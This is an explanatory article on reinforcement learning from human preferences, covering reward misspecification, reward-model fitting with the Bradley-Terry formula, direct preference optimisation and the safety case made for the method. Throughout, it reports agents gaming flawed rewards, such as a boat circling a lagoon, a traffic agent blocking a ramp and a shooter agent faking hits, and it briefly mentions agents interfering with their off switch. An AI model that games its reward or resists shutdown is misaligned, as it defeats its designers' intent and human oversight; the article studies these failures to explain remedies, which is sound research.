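# Reinforcement learning from human preferences as a way to reduce unpredictable behaviour of AI agents

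## Why do agents trained on a written reward surprise their makers?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes a series of actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes over time to collect more of it. People usually write the reward themselves, as a short piece of code or a points system. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people instead compare short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns from their choices what to reward. The AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind proposed a version of this for modern neural networks in 2017, partly as a safety measure, because agents trained on written rewards often scored well in ways that nobody had foreseen or wanted.

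### A boat race as a learning problem

One of those agents played CoastRunners, a video game in which the player races a motorboat around a course against other boats. The game is the agent's environment, meaning everything outside the agent that responds to what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard description: at each step *t*, the agent receives an observation from the environment and sends back an action. In the traditional set-up, the environment also supplies a reward *r*ₜ, a single number. In the boat race, the observation is the current state of the game, the action is a movement of the controls, and the reward is the points just gained.

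The policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation, and it is usually a neural network. Training looks for a policy that makes the total reward large. The total is normally *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so that points now count for slightly more than points later. At the start the policy is close to random, so the boat moves erratically and only occasionally hits something that scores. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high totals more likely, the agent plays again, and the cycle repeats, possibly for thousands of hours of simulated play.

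Nobody shows the agent how to race, and nothing in the training procedure refers to a race, so the designers can convey what they want only through a single number, the reward. The same is true outside games, where a set of software tests used to grade a coding agent's work is also a written reward.

### The boat that did not finish

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, discusses the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

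The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored, on average, 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

In this case the agent optimised its reward successfully. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that calling it reward hacking, as is usual, unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed score. They observe that in many of the catastrophic cases in the literature, the agent moves in literal loops, repeatedly collecting the same reward for "progress".

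The game score was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the problem in terms of two rankings of behaviour, one by what the designers want (*r*\*) and one by the score they train on (*r̃*). The reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* does not rank behaviours in the same order as *r*\*. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the agent towards behaviour that raises *r̃* and lowers *r*\*. In CoastRunners, the targets lay along the course, so points and progress went together for the ways of playing that the designers had in mind, but the score misranked a way of playing that they had not thought of.

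*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem using an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. If the designer rewards the use of bleach because clean offices usually use a lot of it, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

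### Why more training makes it worse

More practice does not necessarily correct an agent's silly strategy, because the learning algorithm receives only the points, and further training makes whatever earns the most points more likely. Early on, this presumably improved both the boat's score and its racing, since a boat that steers at random hits few targets and gets nowhere. Once the boat was skilled enough to manage the lagoon circuit, circling earned more points than racing, and further practice made it better at circling. Amodei and colleagues make the related point that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward will not be inclined to stop.

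A loop can earn more total reward than finishing the task, even when finishing gives a far larger single reward. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy reward gives a large sum *M* for reaching the final goal, and *M*/20 per step for staying at a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can score again. If the round trip takes much more than twenty steps, going for the goal averages less than *M*/20 per step, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the stepping stone for good. The designer's mistake can be as small as giving a little credit for something that is only useful as a means.

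Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. They took four simulated environments (road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid) and constructed nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agent never saw. They varied the agent's capability mostly by changing the size of its network. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In Riverraid they also varied the length of training, using a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued.

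The traffic example from Pan and colleagues shows how sensible a bad proxy can look. The designer wants short commutes and rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the ramp onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, so the average speed went up, but the people on the ramp were stuck and the average commute grew much longer. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, as it did in four of the nine cases, so the good behaviour of weaker agents gave little warning. Five of the nine proxies led to this kind of harm and four did not, but Pan and colleagues built them all to be faulty, so these figures don't estimate how often real rewards fail.

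### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The surprises described so far are strategies that score well but that the agent's makers did not foresee. People also call agents unpredictable because of two other problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

Results may vary from one training run to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed enough for a statistical test to indicate that they came from different distributions. Fixing the seed can remove this variation in a simulator. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, while different seeds gave final scores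 that varied by about 7%.

Agents built on language models vary from run to run even after training. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found differences between repeated attempts at programming tasks even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove chance from the model's choice of words. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five tries, but only 12 of them every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the missing quality consistency, meaning similar results under identical conditions. Consistency does not protect against a bad reward, since a boat that circled the lagoon on every run would also be consistent.

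An agent may also behave differently in new situations. In the game CoinRun, the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were trained on this version and then tested with the coin elsewhere. They ran competently to the end of the level and missed the coin. The reward was right, since it was given for getting the coin, but during training the agents earned the same reward by going to the end, and they learned that easier goal instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and found that more varied training helped a great deal. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Amodei and colleagues likewise distinguish a wrong objective from a correct objective that meets unfamiliar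 conditions.

The 2017 proposal to train agents from human preferences was aimed at strategies that their makers had not foreseen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that an agent may behave badly, or even dangerously, if its designers replace a complicated goal with an easier stand-in or describe the goal slightly incorrectly. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) makes much the same argument, and adds that a person who keeps watching can spot and correct undesired behaviour as it appears.

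### Could people just write better rewards?

The evidence on how experts write rewards makes it hard to believe that bad rewards come from carelessness, or that more care would fix them.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning; 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The first twelve participants used a 6-by-6 grid and struggled with it. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and becomes hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The task is to spend as many as possible of 200 steps not hungry.

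A reward in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward was 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other incentives, such as a bonus for not being thirsty, a practice known as reward shaping. Booth and colleagues then computed the best possible policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did the task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 of the 30 experts (53%) had written a reward that did not reliably describe the task.

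One participant's failed reward shows how this happens. It gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and +1 for neither. These values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each condition is, but the agent maximises their sum over time. On the sixteen-square grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. A trip from the water to the food and back might consist of nine steps out at +0.3, if the agent does not get thirsty on the way, about ten steps of eating at +1, and nine steps back at −1, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That totals 3.7 points over 28 steps, whereas standing at the water and drinking for 28 steps gives up to 8.4. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, the same kind of failure as in CoastRunners.

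Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants reasoned in this way, asking how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Participants tried about four different rewards each, but this trial and error did not solve the problem and introduced another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard learning algorithm. The study gave participants, mostly students, an hour with a toy problem, so it is a limited test of professional practice. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to get wrong, and they seldom come with a correct answer to check against.

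Knox and colleagues examined rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. They checked whether each reward gave a higher score to a car that stays parked or to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. They roughly estimate that none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one had been written for a racing game. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars' behaviour, and suggest that the designers had caught those and patched the reward. All eight teams that described their process had worked by trial and error, which can only fix problems that appear during testing.

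Language models can now write rewards too, and agents trained on them often score higher than agents trained on human-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems, and two of its authors watched and rated the resulting behaviour. On tests of walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark was partly at fault, because simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another test, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small, with only two raters, but faults such as hopping backwards instead of walking are easy to see.

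That last judgement is much easier than writing the reward. Knox and colleagues remark that people struggle to score whole stretches of behaviour consistently, but can sometimes easily say which of two is better. For example, anyone who has seen the boat circling in its lagoon next to one getting round the course can say which is racing.

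## How do human comparisons become a reward?

A person who prefers a clip of the racing boat to one of the circling boat supplies at most one bit of information. The learning algorithm needs a number for every step of play, which is far more scoring than a person could practically do. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, on a person's choices between clips and used it to score everything the agent did.

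### The training loop

As the agent plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more reward, which the reward model calculates at each step. A second program picks pairs of clips from that play and shows them to a judge. A third keeps refitting the reward model to the judge's choices and passes each updated version to the learning algorithm. All three run at the same time, so the agent keeps training while the judge decides.

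The reward model is a fairly small network that outputs a single number, written *r̂*. Its input was the last four screen frames for Atari games, and the robot's current observation and action for simulated robots. The reward model keeps changing while the agent trains, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before.

Leike and colleagues point out that this design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical advantages of this split. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, so well-understood techniques apply. Researchers can test the reward model on its own, before any agent trains on it. The agent can also learn from all of its play, including the large part that nobody judged.

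### What the judge sees

The judge watches two clips side by side, each between 1 and 2 seconds long, and has four possible answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, it's a tie, or "can't tell". The program stores each of the first three answers as two numbers that add up to 1, μ(1) for the left clip and μ(2) for the right. If the judge prefers the left clip, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. If the judge prefers the right clip, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are 0.5. If the judge can't tell, the program leaves the pair out of the reward model's training data.

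The written instructions asked judges to "select the one in which better things happen", and to consider only events they saw in the clip. The two clips usually started from different situations, and judges were to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. If a clip began just after the agent had been killed, they were to treat that clip as average play.

These instructions matter because a clip can be good for the events it contains or for how well placed it leaves the agent for later. The judge assesses only the events, and the learning algorithm is used to learn which actions lead to good events later.

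### From choices to numbers

To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed a formula that turns its outputs into a prediction about the judge. They used one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the predicted probability that the judge chooses the first clip. R₁ is the total reward of the first clip, which is the sum of the reward model's outputs *r̂*(oₜ, aₜ) over the clip's steps, where oₜ is the observation and aₜ the action at step *t*. R₂ is the same total for the second clip. The function exp(x) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the hats on P̂ and *r̂* mark them as estimates.

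Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, and the predicted chance that the judge picks the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73.1%. Equal totals would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

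"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time. Without this change, the predicted chance of a judge choosing the clip with the lower reward would shrink towards zero as the gap in reward grew, but real judges sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. In the example, the change lowers the prediction from 73.1% to 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 70.8%.

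Fitting the reward model means adjusting its network so that its predictions match the stored answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

loss(*r̂*) = − Σ [ μ(1) ln P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) ln P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

The sum Σ runs over all the stored comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to what the judge did, and large when it gave a low one. For the pair of clips with totals of 2.0 and 1.0, the four answers have these effects:

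| Judge's answer | μ(1), μ(2) | Loss, plain formula | Loss, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip better | 1, 0 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Second clip better | 0, 1 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Tie | ½, ½ | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Can't tell | not stored | none | none |

The fitting procedure changes the network to lower the loss, and it makes bigger changes after answers that the network predicted badly. With the plain formula, the push on the gap between the two totals equals the error in the prediction. If the person chooses the first clip, to which the model gave a 73% probability, the gap widens with a push of 0.27; if they choose the second, it narrows with a push of 0.73. A tie also narrows the gap, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the totals are equal.

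The allowance for random answers matters most when the two totals are far apart. If they differed by 10 points and the judge picked the lower one, the formula without the allowance would give a loss of about 10, and a single accidental choice could distort the fit. With the allowance, the loss cannot exceed about 3.

The judge never indicates which moment of a clip was the good one, yet the reward model has to give a number to every step. It can learn these numbers from many comparisons, though not from a single one. Suppose clips from a driving game tend to win when the car overtakes someone, whether the road is snowy or clear. A reward model that rewarded overtaking would predict the judge's choices well, while one that rewarded snow would get many of them wrong. If every overtaking clip happened to be snowy, it would be impossible to tell from the comparisons which of the two explained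 the choices.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to differences in reward. It recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make one of the model's assumptions explicit by multiplying the rewards by a coefficient for how rational the judge is. If the coefficient is 0, the judge picks at random. If it is 5, a judge comparing clips with total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 would pick the first 99.3% of the time. Christiano and colleagues in effect set the coefficient to 1 for every judge and every pair, but in real people it may vary.

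### Why only differences count

Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), which depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 4 to the reward of every step would raise the totals of two 25-step clips from 2 and 1 to 102 and 101, but the predicted probability would stay at 73.1%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward, which is arbitrary. A reward of zero does not mean that the behaviour was neutral, and a positive reward does not mean that anyone approved of it. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that their average was zero, and also rescaled them to a constant spread.

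Adding a constant to every reward does no harm as long as every policy collects rewards for the same number of steps, since every total changes by the same amount. It would matter if the agent could end the game early. The agent would gain by staying alive as long as possible if the constant were large and positive, and by ending the game at once if it were large and negative. In the 2017 experiments, the agents got no signal that a game had ended, and play continued as one long episode. Christiano and colleagues did this because the end of an episode can give away information about the task, but it also removed this problem.

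For the same reason, a comparison gives no information about anything the two clips have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. A person sees one path over the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, and picks the path around. The choice rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good, bad or indifferent. To learn that, the robot would need a comparison in which only one path reaches the goal.

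### Which clips to ask about, and when

Most pairs of clips would teach the reward model little, either because the clips look alike or because the model already predicts which one the human will prefer. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models instead of a single one. They trained each model on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The models' predictions therefore tend to differ more where there are few comparisons. The researchers put the three models' outputs on the same scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward.

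The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show the judge, and each model predicted the judge's choice for each pair. The program then showed the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the program would send the pair to the judge, because the answer would show that at least one model was badly wrong. If they gave 75%, 73% and 71%, it probably would not. It would also leave out a pair if all three models gave 50%, because the two clips may simply be equally good.

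Disagreement is easy to compute, but it is only a stand-in for how much an answer would improve the agent. Three networks can also agree and all be wrong, in which case their disagreement gives no reason to ask a human. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tests it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The timing of the questions also matters. The agent behaves almost at random at first, so a reward model fitted only to early clips is based only on clumsy behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no judge has seen, and the reward model has to estimate their value. Leike and colleagues explain that the estimate may be too high, and the agent then learns to seek out those situations. A judge who is still answering questions will see clips of this behaviour and can prefer other clips. When the researchers stopped asking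 questions early, an agent playing Pong learned to keep the ball going back and forth instead of trying to win.

The researchers therefore collected comparisons throughout training, but more often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, so that the agent had a usable reward from the beginning. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level by two million steps. For the Atari games, the program also kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of bad play did not outnumber the new ones.

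### Earlier systems

Much of this design existed before 2017. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched an agent play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. TAMER fitted a model to these signals, and the agent chose the move that the model predicted the person would like most. By its third game, the agent was clearing about 66 lines, while other learning methods were clearing at most 5 at that stage. Three of the four other methods eventually cleared far more lines than TAMER, one of them more than 500,000, but they needed between 1,500 and 5,000 games to do so.

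TAMER already used a learned model instead of a written reward, but the trainer gave scores, not comparisons, and the agent did not plan ahead. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that the agent doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers a move's long-term effects. The trainer therefore has to do more than in the 2017 method, since approving a move requires knowing where it will lead.

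Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. One group, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, wanted to train swarms of robots. They knew what the swarm as a whole should do, but not what reward to give a single robot. In their method, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way of choosing the next demonstration to make the expert's answer as useful as possible. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that started from an expert's own demonstration. A simulated judge did the ranking in both cases, so the figure does not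 account for human error.

Akrour and colleagues showed the expert whole demonstrations. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) introduced the use of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, as they thought people would find them easier to assess. One of their ways of choosing questions resembles the 2017 ensemble. It draws two policies that both fit the answers so far, runs them from the same starting point, and asks the expert to compare the two runs if they differ enough. Their experiments also used a simulated judge, and their method assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whatever looks most like it.

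Christiano and colleagues mainly increased the scale. Earlier methods described behaviour with a short list of weighted features, which worked for problems with a few moving parts. The 2017 method learned from raw screen images and controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They estimate that it used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the work of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge.

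### From clips to written answers

Two years later, a group at OpenAI that included some of the same people applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The judge read a prompt and picked the best of four answers. Reading the prompt takes time, so they showed four answers instead of two to get more use out of each reading. The predicted chance that an answer wins is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With two answers this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and scores of 2.0 and 1.0 again give the higher-scoring answer a 73.1% chance.

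The reward model for text is usually a language model itself, since the score depends on what the text means. Designers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the original language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

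Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the differences between training game-playing agents and training language models. A game-playing agent takes a long series of actions, each of which affects what it sees next. In the usual set-up for language models, the prompt comes from a fixed collection, the entire answer counts as one action, and the reward model gives it one score, so there are no later rewards to add up or discount. The policy also starts out as a capable language model instead of a network that acts at random. An agent that uses a language model to operate tools over many turns is closer to the game-playing agent, and Lambert notes that designers can treat such exchanges as longer episodes.

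The arbitrary zero point also carries over, but each prompt has its own because judges only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for medical advice therefore does not mean that the poem is the better answer.

The need for new comparisons during training depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons in advance, from the original model's answers, and also tried collecting them throughout training. The timing made no difference for story style. For one of the two summarising tasks, judges preferred the model trained with ongoing comparisons 71% of the time, and the model trained only on comparisons collected in advance often wrote inaccurate summaries.

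### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They started from the usual training goal, a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Mathematicians can write down the best possible policy for this goal exactly, and the equation also works in reverse, so that any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best:

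r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms can go into the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, and training then adjusts the policy itself until its implied rewards fit the judges' choices.

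For example, if β = 0.5 and a policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to give one answer and half as likely to give another, the implied rewards differ by 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.69. This corresponds to a 67% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. If judges choose it more often than that, training raises its probability relative to the other answer.

Direct preference optimisation is simpler than the full procedure and takes less computation. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well. Its standard form uses a fixed set of comparisons, ideally between answers from the starting model, and the policy generates no new answers during training. Judges therefore cannot mark down bad behaviour that the policy picks up along the way, unless the designers stop and collect new comparisons.

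## Why would comparisons make surprising actions rarer?

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the method in June 2017, and the press covered it largely as safety research. Engadget (2017) wrote that the method might avoid the "unwelcome surprises" of an AI that solves problems on its own, and compared an agent's cheating to shoving everything on the floor into a closet and calling the room clean. Axios (2017) quoted Dario Amodei, who thought worried people should "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today".

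The reasons for expecting fewer surprises appear in papers, announcements and interviews, mostly by Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Shane Legg. Put together, the argument has four premises:

- People recognise good behaviour more easily than they define it.
- A judge reacts to what the agent does, including things that no designer imagined.
- The questions continue during training, so a judge can catch an exploit soon after it appears.
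- The system learns the goal separately from the behaviour, so people can check and correct the goal itself.

### Recognising, defining and doing

Amodei explained why written rewards fail outside games in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A simple script can determine who has won at chess or Go, but a personal assistant has to make its owner's life easier without, for example, passing private information to the owner's boss. Writing all of that into a reward would take a very long time, and the programmer would probably make an error. A short reward is easier to code correctly but contains too little information to describe the goal. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) writes that people may know what a good solution would be and still not know how to code it as a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and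 Brunskill (2025) still describe human-designed rewards as frequently misaligned with what people want.

The standard example in 2017 was a simulated robot doing a backflip, which OpenAI called "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula based mainly on backward rotation and height. The robot trained with it did flip, though less elegantly than one trained with under an hour of comparisons. So writing the reward was harder than judging the result, but it was possible, even in an example that the method's inventors had picked.

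Judging an action may also be easier than performing it. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that ranking clips of backflips is a lot easier than doing a backflip yourself. If so, people could train agents to do things without being able to demonstrate them.

DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues), depends on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The paper supports the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

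They also name exceptions, such as a bare yes or no, which is about as hard to judge as to produce. They expect judging to be easier than producing again if the user also asks for an explanation. Some outcomes, such as machine code, are too technical for an unaided person to judge, and others, such as a new gene in an ecosystem, take too long to show their effects. For these, the agenda proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people first train agents on simpler tasks and then use them as assistants when judging a more capable agent. For example, a person judging an agent that writes fantasy novels might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

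The scheme works only if each assistant's task is easier to judge than the task it helps with. If no assistant covers an aspect of the novel, the writing agent may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would lead to larger mistakes further up. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said the recursive part was still "basically only in the idea stage".

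### Judging what nobody imagined

A designer who writes the reward by hand has to predict the agent's behaviour from a formula. Amodei told Wiblin that this is hard because small changes in the reward can lead to big differences in behaviour, and a person can think they understand the reward and get something very different. Side effects make this worse, since the designer would have to include the "10,000 other things" people care about.

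A judge looks at the behaviour instead, and can object to actions that nobody predicted, such as a boat going round in circles in a lagoon or a robot breaking a window. This is the strongest part of the argument, because written rewards fail when their designers don't foresee such actions.

Some unexpected actions are useful, though. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which no human would have made. Leike compared this move with the circling boat when talking to the Future of Life Institute. Both systems did something a person wouldn't do, but only Move 37 served the goal of the task. An agent that only imitated people would probably have finished the boat race, but it would not have played Move 37. Comparisons are meant to leave the agent free to find its own methods while people judge the results.

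For that to work, the judge has to see the results. A person comparing a few seconds of play around Move 37 with a few seconds around a conventional move would probably have preferred the conventional one. The end of a Go game shows whether the move worked, but a short clip usually stops before the outcome is clear.

### Catching an exploit during training

Amodei described the process to Wiblin as "gradual preference elicitation", in which the judge keeps seeing the consequences of earlier choices. Leike gave an example from the Atari game Hero, in which the player gets points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting, and turn away so that it missed. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it were about to hit, so the agent could collect the reward repeatedly. Further comparisons can teach the reward model to stop rewarding this trick.

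This depends on the trick appearing in the clips, and the judge sees only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, according to DeepMind's announcement by Leike and colleagues. A sample this small is often enough to catch loops like this one, because training makes a loop that earns reward more and more common.

A judge may never see a rare action, so comparisons are less likely to discourage it. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 clips, chosen at random. A habit that appears in 1% of clips will come up about 20 times, but an action that appears in one clip out of 10,000 has only an 18% chance of coming up at all (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Choosing pairs for which several reward models make different predictions could improve those odds, but only if the predictions differ for pairs that include the action.

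### Actions that cannot be undone

Even a judge who catches the first surprising action sees it only after it has happened. In a simulator this hardly matters, since the researchers can restart the program. Leike and colleagues point out that outside simulators some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as an assistant sending an email it should never have written or a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. They call feedback on the agent's own behaviour "only reactive". A judge's choice can make a second such email less likely but cannot undo the first. This is therefore a better argument that surprising actions would not become habits than that they would not happen at all.

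A reward model can prevent the first instance of a surprising action only if it is accurate about situations the agent has never been in and the agent consults it before acting. The agenda suggests asking people about hypothetical behaviour. It also suggests blocking dangerous actions outright, because an agent may accept a large penalty if it expects a larger reward later. However, people would then have to know which actions are dangerous, so they would again need some of the foresight that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

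### A learned goal is still a proxy

Learning the goal separately makes faults easier to trace. Leike and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent misbehaves, researchers can ask whether the reward model is wrong or whether the agent has failed to learn what it rewards. These two faults would be hard to tell apart in a single network trained directly to act well.

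The agenda was meant to solve a class of problems at once, including agents that interfere with their own off switch and agents that cause needless side effects. Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let *H* be the set of histories of behaviour that avoid these problems. If *H* is not empty, we can define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to *H*. The best policy for that reward function behaves acceptably.

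The proof does not show how to find this reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model must also have enough capacity to represent it, learn it from a realistic amount of data, and generalise correctly, and that the agent must then learn to do what the model rewards.

The argument is weakest on generalisation. The agent maximises the output of a network rather than the judge's actual approval. The network extends a few thousand choices to millions of situations, and those choices constrain the agent only where the network extends them correctly. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at expressing their own uncertainty and give very confident answers even in unfamiliar situations. The team had not yet tried adding a program to detect such situations.

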